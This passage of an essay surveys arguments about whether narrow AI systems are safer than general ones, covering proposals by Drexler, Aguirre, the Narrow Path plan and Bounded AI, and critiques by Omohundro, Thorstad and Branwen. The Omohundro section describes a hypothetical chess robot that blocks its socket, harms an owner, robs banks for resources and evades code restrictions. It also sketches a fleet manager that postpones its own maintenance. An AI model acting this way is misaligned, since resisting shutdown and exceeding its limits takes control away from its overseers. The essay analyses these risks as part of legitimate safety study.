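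The argument gives a company a reason not to build a self-modifying agent, but it does not stop anyone who wants one for other reasons, such as curiosity or ambition. Drexler accepts this. He thinks people will probably build AGI unless somebody actively prevents it, because so many want to, and that advanced services would make it easier to build. He also sees "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. Services that feed into one another might start to behave like an agent that nobody designed, and he wants more research on how to avoid that. He hopes that by the time dangerous agents appear, people will have strong AI services to help keep those agents in check.

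### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, puts less faith in incentives. Writing in early 2025, he saw companies shifting towards expert-level, general-purpose agents, the kind of product that Drexler had thought offered little. He blames this on the profits from replacing human workers and the rivalry between countries. He argues in *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) that governments should step in, and offers a way to decide which systems they should stop.

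He reads AGI as "autonomous general intelligence" and considers a system most dangerous when it is strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system is strong in *autonomy* if it can carry out tasks with many steps, or take complex actions that matter in the real world, without much human oversight, or if someone could easily make it do so. It is strong in *generality* if it has a wide scope, succeeds at tasks it was not specifically trained for, and has a significant ability to learn new ones. It is strong in *intelligence* if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best, or across a broad range of tasks if it is general.

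The number of strong properties sets a system's risk tier, from tier 0 for none to tier 3 for all three. Aguirre himself rates autonomous vehicles as strong in autonomy and weak in generality, and image classifiers as weak in autonomy. He rates AlphaFold, a DeepMind program that predicts the three-dimensional shape of proteins, as strong in intelligence and weak in generality. The other ratings in this table are based on his definitions.

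| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless car | Strong: drives with nobody supervising each decision | Weak: only drives | Strong if it drives as well as an expert | 1 or 2 |
| Face matcher | Weak: returns a score or a list | Weak: only compares faces | Strong if it matches trained examiners | 0 or 1 |
| Watson (2011) | Weak: answers clues and makes moves inside a game | Weak: one format of question | Strong: beat two champions | 1 |
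| AlphaFold | Weak: gives a researcher a predicted structure | Weak: only predicts structures | Strong | 1 |
| Language-model agent (2026) | Strong: completes long tasks through other software | Strong | Strong for the leading models | 3 |

Aguirre's scheme mainly ranks systems by how much they could do if they escaped control. A driverless car moves up a tier as it improves, because it gains a second strong property, even though a car that drives badly is more dangerous to pedestrians. He would leave crashes to ordinary road regulation.

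Autonomy is the hardest of the three to rate. Aguirre lists GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, as weak in autonomy, but he also says that people can turn language models into agents by wrapping software around them. These statements are consistent only if the agents people built on GPT-4 were too unreliable to raise its rating. To rate a language model's autonomy, an inspector therefore has to give it tools and see how much it can do on its own, because testing it as a chatbot wouldn't show this.

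Aguirre's tiers also apply to one system at a time. He names financial trading bots as an example of strong autonomy, and a bot that can only trade would usually be in tier 1 or 2. Rating each bot separately would have missed the interactions behind the 2010 flash crash. Tier 1 does leave some room to consider such interactions, since its requirements before release depend on "risk and use".

### What the proposals say about narrow systems

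Aguirre proposes that developers of a system with all three properties should face strict liability, so they would be responsible for the harm it caused even if nobody could prove a mistake. Liability would also be "joint and several", so an injured person could claim the full amount from any of the companies involved, and the companies would divide it among themselves. He compares this with the rules for explosives and other abnormally dangerous products.

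Developers of narrow systems can claim a "safe harbor", which returns them to ordinary liability for proven fault. Aguirre defines a narrow system as one with "a fixed and quite limited scope of tasks and operations" that developers specifically designed and trained it to do. Safe harbors also cover "weak" systems, roughly those below expert level at their intended tasks, and "passive" systems, which have very little ability to act without direct human involvement "even under modest modification". That phrase should exclude a chatbot that a customer could easily turn into an agent. A developer can also qualify by showing that a system is safe and controllable, or that it used little computing power.

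A developer has to prepare a safety case, a documented argument that the system meets the description, and an agency or accredited auditor then has to approve it. The exception is the computing route, which needs only credible estimates. Aguirre says self-driving cars would keep the considerable regulation they already have but would not face the enhanced liability.

Each higher tier has stricter requirements for training and release. In tier 1, developers could train freely but might need an approved safety case before release. Tier 2 systems would need registration before training, and a safety case and independent audits before release. For tier 3, a national authority would have to approve the safety plan before training began, and the finished system would need, among other things, an off switch that nobody could remove.

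Aguirre backs all this with a cap on computing power. He would prohibit any model trained with more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations, or run at more than 10²⁰ operations per second, until governments agreed internationally to raise the cap. This would barely affect narrow systems. By his figures, GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, and AlphaFold took a hundred-thousandth of that, about 2 × 10²⁰, which is one five-millionth of the training cap.

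A fixed cap also weakens with time, as Aguirre acknowledges. He cites a study of image recognition in which the computing power needed for a given level of performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year, which amounts to a factor of about 98 (2.5⁵) over five years. If the largest models followed the same trend, regulators would have to lower a cap of 10²⁷ operations to about 10²⁵ after five years to keep out equally capable systems.

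The Future of Life Institute, which Aguirre helped to found, published its own proposal, *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025), a month before his essay. It uses the same three properties, which it calls "the three core areas required for AGI", to sort systems into tiers of rising risk, with stricter standards for higher tiers. The institute compares this with the five classes that American law uses for drugs, and presents the tiers as a way to avoid "innovation-stifling governmental overreach". Under such rules, most narrow systems get lighter treatment because they have fewer of the three properties.

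Aguirre writes in a footnote that an AI with expert skill in virology should probably go in a higher tier "even if narrow and passive". This exception fits the concern about misuse of biological design tools, but it also weakens the scheme's main idea. If a narrow system's subject can move it to a higher tier, regulators need a list of dangerous subjects as well as a count of properties.

### Tools can still hurt people

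Aguirre uses "tool AI" more loosely than Karnofsky, to mean any AI that people can reliably control, including general systems of roughly human ability and agents with guaranteed limits. He writes that a tool "isn't inherently unsafe", but he does not claim that such tools are safe. He compares a chainsaw with a pet tiger. Both can kill, but a chainsaw has no aims of its own, and people know a good deal about how to handle one.

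*Engineering the future*, the ninth chapter of Aguirre's essay *Keep The Future Human* (web edition), describes several dangers that would remain even if nobody built AGI. An AI tool could give a would-be poisoner the equivalent of a loyal team of chemists. People could use AI to impersonate others, for fraud or to mislead the public. Many workers could lose income, even if fewer jobs disappeared entirely. Companies could use AI to hold people's attention and manipulate them, as social media firms already do with simpler programs. Aguirre's answer to whether society can manage such tools is "a clear...maybe".

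These concessions weaken Aguirre's position less than they seem to. He wants to prevent an irreversible loss of control, and society has at least some experience of managing fraud, unemployment and dangerous chemicals. But his argument doesn't support the stronger claim that limited systems are safe. The distinction between a dangerous tool and something beyond human control also matters little to a person hit by a driverless car.

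He would also like tools that act on their own to come with guarantees: a number for the probability of a given failure and "a reason to believe that number", as engineers already provide in other safety-critical fields. One route is formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program has a property, such as letting a human shut it down. Programmers can do this today for short programs and simple properties. Aguirre hopes AI will extend it to much larger programs, and calls the plan very ambitious.

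Aguirre thinks that narrow tools in the hands of scientists could deliver nearly everything people want from AGI, but he also concedes that cures for disease would come later. "This is a real cost," he writes. He argues that waiting loses little because almost everyone could still enjoy the benefits once someone found a safe way to build AGI, whereas a disaster would be permanent. That argument works for humanity as a whole but is much less persuasive for someone with a fatal illness now, and how much weight to give that person depends on how likely the disaster is. Aguirre thinks it very likely. A reader who puts the odds at one in a thousand could accept his reasoning and still reject the delay.

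Narrow tools may also be harder to build than proponents of this view assume. Aguirre points out that although driving is nominally a narrow task, a car needs extensive knowledge of the world to do it reliably enough.

### Four prohibitions

Miotti, davekasten and Tolga (2024), in *A Narrow Path*, start from the assumption that superintelligence, AI vastly more capable than people, could cause human extinction. The first phase of their plan is meant to stop anyone from building it for 20 years. Later phases would set up international institutions and then develop the science needed to keep very powerful AI under human control. The first phase rests on four conditions:

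- **No AI improves AI.** AI systems may not play a major role in the research or development of better ones.
- **No AI can break out of its environment,** meaning the computers and networks that its operators have assigned to it.
- **No AI is unbounded.** People must be able to say in advance what a system can and cannot do.
- **General ability has a cap.** No system may reach a superhuman level at general tasks.

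The word "general" in the last condition leaves room for narrow systems. Even if AlphaFold predicts protein shapes better than any human, it can still meet this condition, because that is only one task. A face matcher or Watson would meet the second and third conditions fairly easily. A language-model agent that writes code and uses the web might struggle to meet any of the four.

The first condition is the most demanding. It is meant to prevent a runaway in which each generation of AI builds a better one faster than people can supervise, and to stop determined groups from using AI to get round the other limits. Miotti and colleagues would still let a language model write trivial functions and a coding assistant correct typing errors, but they would not let a model adjust its own parameters. Much ordinary work falls between those cases. An engineer might ask an assistant to write a short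 program that tries out different training settings and keeps the best. The code is routine, but its purpose is to improve an AI. Many programmers now begin with an assistant's draft and edit it, and it is not obvious when that help becomes "major". Companies whose business is AI research would fiercely resist a strict rule, but a loose one would achieve little.

Miotti and colleagues say that they reduced the rule's burden by applying it only to "found systems", AI that developers produce through mathematical optimisation instead of writing it by hand. This exempts most ordinary software but not much modern AI, because developers use optimisation to set the weights of any neural network. ChatGPT and face matchers are both found systems. On a strict reading, a company might break the rule by using an automated search to find a better design for a face matcher, although the result would threaten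 no one.

The condition also conflicts with Drexler's model, which depends on AI that helps to develop AI. He cites programs from 2017 that searched for better network designs and training methods, and expects such tools to take over more of the research. He thinks this can be safe if the systems doing the research stay separate from the products and no single agent contains the whole process. Miotti and colleagues worry about the speed of the process, wherever it happens.

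A less demanding plan would drop the first condition, keep the other three and add regular tests of whether people can still control the most capable systems. That would be enough if AI improves slowly, since inspectors would have time to notice a system approaching the cap. If AI could improve very fast, the first condition would be needed, because inspectors relying on the others might find a dangerous system only after someone had built it. Aguirre supports the Narrow Path plan as it stands, but expects it to need more political will and coordination than his own.

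### Capable enough to be useful, limited enough to be safe

A proposal for "Bounded AI" on the discussion forum LessWrong approaches the same problem through the abilities of each system. It pictures a space in which every dimension is one ability, such as designing molecules, writing code or persuading people, so that any system is a point in the space. In one region, systems are useful enough to deliver much of what people hope to get from superintelligence. In another, their combined abilities could cause a catastrophe that nobody could interrupt. If *U* is the useful region and *D* the dangerous one, developers should aim for

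*U* \ *D*,

the points that are in *U* but not in *D*. The proposal calls this the "Goldilocks zone", and presents the claim that it contains enough to be worth having as a conjecture.

Systems in the zone would have uneven abilities. A system for drug research could be superb at chemistry but know nothing about politics or persuasion, which it would need to talk its way past its operators. Driving is a harder case because the same ability that lets a car steer through a crowded street also lets it steer into the crowd. The proposal calls a field high-risk if the beneficial abilities are difficult to separate from the harmful ones, and it lists self-driving cars alongside medical research and psychotherapy.

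Besides capping a system's abilities, developers would therefore have to show that its effects stay within set bounds and that people can interrupt it before harm becomes unacceptable, both inside its field and outside it. In a robotaxi's own field, driving, a speed limit bounds its effects and a remote stop command lets people interrupt it. Outside that field, the car should have no connection through which it could affect, say, a bank or a power station. People need to be surer that they can stop a system when they are less certain about its abilities.

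All of this applies to the whole installation, including any added tools or monitors. The bounds also require people to understand the field well enough to know which effects are safe. By the proposal's own account, this rules out some of the most attractive uses, such as handing over AI safety research as a whole, though a bounded system might do parts of that research that people could check.

AlphaFold, which is very useful to biologists, is the proposal's best evidence that an AI system can be useful without being able to cause a global catastrophe by itself. It is less clear whether the same is possible for work that takes more varied skills. The proposal also cites the uneven abilities of early-2025 language models, such as one that answered doctoral-level questions but played noughts and crosses badly. But those gaps were accidents of training rather than safety choices, and a developer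 who noticed one would normally try to close it.

Even a system that starts within its intended limits may not stay there. It might gain new abilities by learning or by modifying itself. People might connect it to other software, retrain it, or move it to a field where the old limits no longer apply.

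## The view that the limits will not last

Two writers have given reasons to expect narrow systems to outgrow their limits. Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, argued in 2008 that a machine pursuing almost any goal has reason to protect itself, gather resources and improve its own design. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, pointed mainly to the people who build and buy software. He argued in 2016 that they will keep choosing software that acts because it will outperform software that only advises.

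### The chess robot

Omohundro (2008) opens with a robot that plays chess, which sounds harmless, and warns that it would be dangerous unless its designers were very careful. He works the example through in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013). The robot has a utility function that counts only games won against good players. It takes whichever action *a* has the highest expected utility:

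EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

The sum runs over every possible outcome *o*. P(*o* | *a*) is the robot's estimate of how likely that outcome is if it takes action *a*, and U(*o*) is the outcome's score.

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the robot would win 1,000 more games if it kept running and none if its owner unplugged it, and that there is a 50% chance the owner will unplug it. Doing nothing has an expected utility of 500. If blocking the socket cut the chance of unplugging to 10%, the expected utility would rise to 900. The robot would therefore block the socket, although nobody gave it the goal of staying on. Its score also includes no penalty for hurting people, so Omohundro thinks it might kill an owner who kept trying to unplug it.

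His other "drives" follow the same pattern. Computing power, chess books and tutors would all help the robot win, which gives it a reason to break into computers and rob banks. A better search algorithm would help in every later game, so the robot has a reason to find one early. If someone tried to make the robot play draughts as well, it would resist, because the change would make it play less chess.

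Omohundro does not think locking the machine out of its own code would help. In the transcript *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he suggests that the machine could build a second program to do the forbidden computation, or add a layer of software above the layer it cannot change. If he is right, a narrow goal offers little protection, because almost anything might help achieve it.

### What the machine would have to know

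Omohundro's conclusions apply only to a certain kind of machine. In the talk, he defines an intelligent system as one that pursues a goal by taking the actions in the world most likely to achieve it. The system must also be "sufficiently powerful" and able to model the future effects of what it does. The chess robot could guard its plug only if its model included the plug, the owner and the games it might play next week, and if it had some way to stop the owner from unplugging it.

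Real game-playing programs don't meet these conditions. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, separates two abilities that Omohundro's robot combines. A system does "agentic planning" if it uses a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. It has "strategic awareness" if that model is broad enough to include what the system would gain from power over people and its surroundings. A system with strategic awareness could predict, about as well as a person could, what would happen if it tried to stop humans from turning it off. Carlsmith says AlphaGo plans, but its model covers only the Go board.

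A face matcher computes a similarity score. It doesn't plan, because it doesn't compare possible outputs by their consequences. During training, the developer's program rather than the matcher optimized for an objective, and training normally ends before a customer installs the matcher.

Watson comes closer, because it had an objective and a way of comparing actions. On *Jeopardy!* it chose its squares, its wagers and when to buzz with the aim of winning. But it based those choices on a model of a quiz game that included nothing about IBM or the electricity supply. It could not consider copying itself to another computer, because its designers had not given it that option.

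A driving planner goes further than either, because it predicts what will happen on each possible path, picks one and moves a heavy machine along it. Carlsmith counts various self-driving cars as agentic planners but doubts that they have strategic awareness. As he understands them, though he has not investigated this, they combine route planning, based on a rather thin model of the world, with short-term predictions about other road users. Such a planner may brake for a technician who steps into the road, but it cannot take into account that the same technician will switch the car off that night.

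Engineers could change that without making the system much more general. Suppose a company used one program to drive a fleet of robotaxis and book their maintenance, with the goal of maximising the fleet's earnings over a month. A day in the workshop would reduce those earnings, so the program could increase them by postponing the booking. It would still only drive cars and manage a calendar, but it would have a small version of the incentive Omohundro describes. His argument may therefore depend more on how far ahead a system plans and which actions it can take than on how many tasks it performs.

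Omohundro also relies on self-improvement to explain why real machines would come to resemble his robot. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could keep spending money to travel in circles. According to the expected utility theorem, an agent avoids such waste only if it behaves as though it were maximising some utility function. Omohundro expects a self-improving machine to find and remove such flaws in itself. In Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), he again derives the drives from repeated self-improvement. A face matcher with fixed weights does not improve itself. The theorem also does not specify the goal, so a machine that values finishing one short job and then stopping can meet its condition too.

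### Useful to have, but would a machine seek it?

Even a machine that understood its own off switch might leave it alone. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that he thinks people run together:

1. Power would help with many different goals.
2. Many intelligent agents would probably pursue it.
3. They would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

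The chess robot robs banks because chess is its only goal. Thorstad, a philosopher, says that money would help with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people's welfare.

Omohundro is closer to this view than his examples suggest. He wants designers to give machines cooperative goals, and he wants laws that restrain machines as they restrain people. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he writes that he has seen no evidence that aligning a machine's goals with human values is extremely hard, although simple proposals tend to recreate the same behaviour in a more complicated form.

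Thorstad also examines a mathematical version of the argument, which Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. In a simplified case, an agent can either shut down for good or enter a room with two states, where it can stay in whichever it prefers. The rewards 1, 2 and 3 are assigned to shutdown and the two room states in every possible order. An agent that cares enough about the future heads for the state worth 3, which is in the room in two-thirds of the orders. Turner and colleagues prove a much more general result, that options leading to more possible futures tend to be best under most ways of shuffling the rewards.

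Thorstad replies by replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland has ten states and the room has two, then five-sixths of the shuffles favour Dreamland, so by the same reasoning as before, most agents would choose it. If a sensible agent would instead see little difference between all those states and a single off switch, then we can infer little from the number of states about whether it would resist being switched off. A particular agent also acts on the rewards it has, whatever most shuffles would favour.

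Those rewards can still go wrong. Thorstad describes an agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys. It learned to value the keys themselves, and where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. He notes that many such examples involve very simple systems, and argues that these errors become rarer as systems learn from a wider range of situations. If so, narrow training makes this failure more likely, which counts against the view that narrowness is safe in itself. His evidence that broad systems do better is fairly weak, however. He asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it gave sensible reasons for refusing, but an answer in a conversation doesn't show what the model would do as an agent with a long task and little supervision.

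*A Case for AI Safety via Law* (2023) quotes Drexler's reply that a system performing a time-limited task gains nothing overall from long-term goals of this kind, and that developers can train it not to plan beyond the task. For example, a translation program that finishes in ten seconds has no use for next year's computing power. The argument works well against the chess robot, whose goal has no end point, but less well for a job that lasts months.

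Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, thinks Omohundro assumes one particular design, a logical machine with explicit goals and a utility score to maximise. Loosemore wrote that no generally intelligent machine of that type existed, whereas about seven billion people were working examples of a different design, in which behaviour comes from many weak constraints acting at once. Today's neural networks are closer to the second design, since they store information across their weights. But Omohundro says explicitly that the design does not matter, provided the system chooses actions that serve a goal.

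Experiments may settle more of this than further argument would. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) stresses that Omohundro's reasoning does not imply that every AI system will protect itself, and adds that researchers can now test his reasoning on language models that use tools and carry out multi-step tasks. Because these tests involve general-purpose agents, researchers would learn very little from them about a facial recognition system.

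### Why people might hand over the controls

A tool could become an agent without any drive of its own. The forum post *Tools want to become agents* describes a user asking an AI for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources available. The AI is one of those resources, so the best plan may be to put it in charge, which would only require the user to agree.

Gwern Branwen (2016), in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, expects users to agree often. He argues against the tool AI proposed by Karnofsky, who thought developers could easily separate working out the best option from acting on it. Watson, for instance, could list its top answers with their scores. Branwen argues on economic grounds that people will have strong reasons to rejoin the two steps.

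One reason is that human checks limit how fast a system can work. Suppose a job takes ten minutes, nine for the software and one for the person who checks the result. If engineers make the software 100 times faster, its part takes 5.4 seconds, but the whole job still takes about 65 seconds. The job is only about nine times faster, and the person's check now takes more than 90 percent of the time. This follows from Amdahl's law: as other steps get faster, the slowest one increasingly limits the overall speed. Branwen gives the example of high-frequency trading, where a human check that took half the time would prevent a firm from ever becoming more than twice as fast. He adds that firms without such checks may struggle to step in when something goes wrong, as he thinks happened in a trading disaster at Knight Capital.

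The human may also stop adding much. In "advanced chess", people play with the help of a computer. Grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from the program's suggestions. By around 2007, according to Branwen, human mistakes increasingly decided games, and some were as simple as clicking on the wrong square. People now contribute mainly by preparing openings. Chess has clear rules and quick feedback, so it is much easier there than in medicine or management to tell when the person has become the weaker partner.

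Branwen also thinks that advice is usually a substitute for what people want. Someone who opens Google Maps wants to be at their destination without driving there. A robotaxi provides that, so it is a good example of his argument. It is still narrow, because it can make a driver's decisions but do nothing else.

### Acting as a way to learn

Branwen also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. An agent can always choose only to give advice, so he reasons that the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool, provided it has enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful. But a company with a fixed budget has to compare the systems it can afford, and Branwen accepts that agents can be harder to build and need much more computing power to train.

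He uses "action" very broadly and finds advantages at several levels. The table's last column compares each one with the limits of a narrow system.

| What the system chooses | Example | Claimed advantage | Effect on a narrow system's limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to compute an answer | It concentrates on the relevant part of a picture, or spends longer on a hard one | Better results for the same computing power | Little, unless it can also look things up in outside systems |
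| How to train | It sets the size of each change to its weights, or picks the next batch of examples | Faster and better learning | None after training, if developers then fix the weights |
| Which data to learn from | It asks for the correct label on the examples it is least sure about | Fewer examples needed | It needs access to people or databases while it learns |
| Its own design | A program tries out many network layouts and settings | Better networks than people design by hand | AI helps to build AI, but the product may still do one task |
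| What to try in its environment | It plays games against itself, or moves a robot arm and sees what happens | It finds strategies that no human example contained | It has to act, at least in a simulation |

Choosing which data to learn from can greatly reduce the amount needed. For example, a learner might have to find the boundary on a line where every point to the left is blue and every point to the right is red. To locate it to within a fraction ε of the line's length, a learner given random points needs a number of examples roughly proportional to 1/ε. A learner that can choose its points checks the colour of the middle one, discards the half that can't contain the boundary and repeats, so it needs only about log₂(1/ε) examples. For an accuracy of one part in a thousand, that is around 10 examples instead of something like 1,000. The saving is usually smaller on real problems, which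 are rarely this simple.

Exploration matters most when success is rare. A robot arm moving at random would almost never pick up a cup, so it would have few successes to learn from. An arm that tries its best guess and then improves on it can make progress. AlphaGo first learned to predict human moves, which made it about as good as a professional. It became superhuman by playing against itself and finding positions that did not appear in the human games.

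But AlphaGo still only played Go. In most of Branwen's other examples, too, the system gains skill or freedom to act without taking on new kinds of task. His argument is therefore mainly a challenge to tool AI, and gives weaker support to the forecast that narrow systems will become general.

The history of language models complicates this argument further. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, gained its wide range of abilities by predicting text in a large, fixed collection, without acting or choosing its own data. Branwen had ranked this kind of passive training lower. He regards GPT-3's training as a form of learning by imitation, because people acting in the world wrote the text, and notes how well GPT-3 could imitate agents as a result. Either way, a system trained to predict provided much of the ability that developers later used in agents.

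### What the market has done so far

Programming assistants have moved in the direction Branwen expected. Early versions suggested the next line of code, whereas newer ones can edit files, run the program and try again if it fails. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a web page from If Anyone Builds It that accompanies a book on extinction risk from AI, argues that AI companies build agents because users want them and it makes business sense. Aguirre described a similar shift in early 2025. Both sources campaign for limits on AI and have a reason to emphasise the trend, but the changes in the products are evidence of it.

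It is harder to tell how much authority firms have given to agents. One company's "agent" may pay invoices without supervision, while another's drafts replies that a clerk must approve. Only the first is strong evidence for Branwen's view, since the second is a tool in Karnofsky's sense.

Specialised systems have also remained in use since general ones arrived. In 2021 Carlsmith gave reasons to expect this. Many tasks, such as translating languages and classifying proteins, seem to need neither planning nor strategic awareness, specialisation has benefits, and the risks of agents may lead developers to build other systems. General language models now translate well, so translation was a poor example of a task that would keep its own system. Biology looks different, because the general agents that Bengio and colleagues describe can operate specialised tools. The narrow model still does the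 specialist work, and the agent decides when to use it.

Specialised systems probably keep their advantage longest where the data are unusual or the answer has to come quickly. A driving system has to interpret lidar readings and respond in a fraction of a second, and general knowledge of history or law won't help it do that. A program that summarises documents has no such protection, because language models already handle text.

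### Rules and the appeal of predictable products

Branwen concedes that regulation, fear of rare disasters and the risk of many machines failing at once could slow or stop the adoption of agents, but he insists that "the pressure will always be there." Law can counter that pressure. A regulator can approve a driving system only for certain roads, and Aguirre's proposed safe harbour would give companies a financial reason to keep a product narrow.

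Many buyers also want a product that does the same thing every day. A car park that reads number plates gains nothing from software that can also negotiate or write poetry, and each extra ability is something else to test. Software can also do more than give advice and still be restricted. A trading program can place thousands of orders without human approval, while its owner limits which contracts it trades and how much it may lose. A firm can therefore get the speed Branwen describes and still keep the program to one task.

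These restraints are weakest in an arms race, because a government that fears losing a war is unlikely to be put off by product liability. In the Edge collection, Omohundro lists autonomous missiles, drones and cyber defences among the systems introduced in 2014, and warns that competition may lead to deployment too soon. Branwen says that American officials had promised to keep humans in control of lethal decisions, but that by 2019 Pentagon papers were discussing autonomous weapons that people would only audit afterwards.

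Narrow products may also be less narrow than they look. A company can take a general language model, disable most of its functions and sell it as an assistant for insurance claims. The product is fairly predictable, but it is limited only by settings and permissions, and the underlying model can still do many other things. An administrator may be able to relax those limits in a few minutes, whereas turning a face matcher into a claims assistant would require building a new system.

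### Evidence that could decide between the forecasts

One could test Branwen's forecast by following the same firms for several years and recording which decisions still need a person's approval, which would be more useful than counting the companies that say they use agents. The forecast implies that firms will drop approval steps as error rates fall, even where mistakes are expensive. If firms keep those steps long after the software has become more accurate than the people checking it, then liability and the wish for predictability matter more than he expected.

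Researchers could test whether general systems will replace specialised ones by comparing them on the same task, with the same budget and time limit, and repeating the comparison as both improve. If general systems were catching up in driving or protein design, that would suggest that specialised systems are temporary. If general agents instead kept using specialised models for the hardest parts, that would suggest a lasting division of labour.

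To test Omohundro's claim, researchers need experiments in which shutdown would prevent a system from finishing its task and nobody has told it to stay on. They would vary how far ahead the system plans, what it knows about the off switch and which actions it can take. If resistance appeared only in systems that plan far ahead and understand how people could stop them, the concern would not apply to ordinary face matchers and quiz machines. It would still apply to the hypothetical fleet manager that postpones its own maintenance, even though that system only drives cars and keeps a calendar.

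## The view that narrow and general differ only in degree, and the tests of generality

A program that drives robotaxis and books their repairs does one job or two, depending on how we count. Bundy, Aguirre and Branwen disagree about a great deal, but all three need some way to tell a narrow system from a general one. Other writers doubt that any single line can separate the two. If these doubters are right, the claim that narrow systems are safe is hard to test, because someone first has to decide which abilities count as separate tasks.

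### Where a line might go

Bundy borrowed his picture of intelligence as a many-dimensional space from Aaron Sloman. In a 1984 essay, *The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds*, Sloman rejected the idea of a single boundary between things that have minds and things that don't. He expected many separate breaks rather than a smooth scale, and wanted researchers to map them. Applied to AI, this means that a system may be past one break (it can plan ahead, say) but short of another (it cannot learn a new word), and neither break has to count as the start of general intelligence.

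The stock examples show that how general a system appears depends heavily on how its tasks are counted. A company's advertising treats driving as a single task, but an engineer might split it into hundreds, from reading a temporary road sign to guessing whether a child will run after a ball. People who agree about what Watson did will still count one task if they go by question format and thousands if they go by type of answer.

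Goertzel (2023), however, argues for a real break between narrow and general AI in *Generative AI vs. AGI*. His "core AGI hypothesis" is that building a system with broad scope and a strong ability to generalise is a different kind of undertaking from building one without them. Goertzel, who brought the term AGI into wide use, admits that AI researchers are nowhere near agreement on this. In practice, he considers a system narrow if people usually have to reprogram it after a small change in the task or setting. Watson fits this description, since engineers needed weeks to adapt it to the TREC questions. Deep Blue does too. Legg and Hutter (2007) write in *Universal Intelligence* that if the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until people had reworked it.

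Language models are hard to classify with this test. Goertzel classed the models of mid-2023 as narrow, but with a scope so wide that they often didn't look narrow to their users. He suggested "closed-scope" as a better term, because he thought the models could do much of what people had written about on the internet but could not apply that skill in very different situations. Morris and colleagues put models like GPT-4 at the lowest level of AGI, a label Goertzel could reject without disputing what GPT-4 could do.

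Another proposal, in Kriuk's self-published book *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026), ranks systems by how many settings developers choose by hand, such as the size of each change to the weights during training. The fewer a system needs while still performing well on varied tasks, the further it has moved beyond narrow AI. A huge language model covers far more tasks than a small one, but its makers still choose dozens of settings, so it may rank no higher. Kriuk concedes that every existing system needs some. His scale is eccentric, but it shows that a system can become more general in one sense without becoming more general in another.

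### Specialists that learn quickly

Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of deep neural networks, thinks generality is the wrong goal. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote, argues that even people are not general. Evolution tuned humans for survival in the physical world, which is why walking feels easy and chess feels hard, while the reverse is true for computers. People overlook their own lack of generality because they can't easily notice what no human can do. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but any good chess program beats him, so Goldfeder and colleagues call him good at chess only by human standards.

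Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had already objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. No brain does everything well, but he thinks a human brain could learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that nobody ever has enough. Memory and lifespan are finite, so a person can deal with only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. The two positions are compatible, since Hassabis's claim about what a brain could learn assumes ideal conditions that his critics say real people never have.

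For machines, the argument is mainly that resources are limited. A system that has to both predict protein structures and fold laundry must divide its capacity, so it will probably perform worse than a specialist at each task. The main example of a specialist is AlphaFold, which works only on proteins. Goldfeder and colleagues also cite the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no single algorithm is best for every problem.

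The theorem is weak support for the case against generality. It averages over every possible problem, including a vast number with no pattern in them, whereas the problems people care about have a lot of structure in common. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on related tasks together can improve performance on them. They point out that some large models send each query to a specialised part of the network, and they count this in favour of specialisation. But the customer still gets one system that does many things. Whether to call it a generalist or a bundle of specialists is mostly a choice of label, which fits the view that no single line separates narrow from general somewhat better than it fits the case against generality.

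Their alternative goal is "superhuman adaptable intelligence", a system that can learn to beat people at any task people do and can learn useful tasks that people can't do, though they admit that they have not defined "useful". They would measure it by how fast it acquires new skills. Despite the word "specialization" in the title, this is not a safety proposal like Aguirre's. A machine that could make itself an expert in any subject within a day might look like a specialist whenever someone inspected it, and an inspector who listed its current skills would learn little about what it could do by the end of the week. Anyone who relies on a system being narrow needs to know what it can learn as well as what it can already do.

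### Every environment at once

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter tried to avoid choosing which tasks to count by including all of them. They picture an agent that repeatedly takes an action and receives an observation and a reward from its environment. Chess can take this form, and so can a maze or a game of guessing how coins will land. Legg and Hutter define the universal intelligence of an agent π as

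Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ whose behaviour a computer could in principle calculate. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, which is at most 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. The measure adds up how well the agent does across all these environments and gives simpler ones more weight. An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit description about one millionth.

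Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess but scores very low on Legg and Hutter's measure. Chess takes a fairly long program to describe, so it carries little weight, and Deep Blue would get almost no reward in other environments. Legg and Hutter compare it with a simple learning program that records what it observed, what it did and what reward followed, then usually repeats whatever brought the most reward. That program would be hopeless at chess, but it ranks above Deep Blue because it can exploit simple patterns in a great many environments. They are not sure that humans would rank especially high either, because much of the brain is specialised for human senses.

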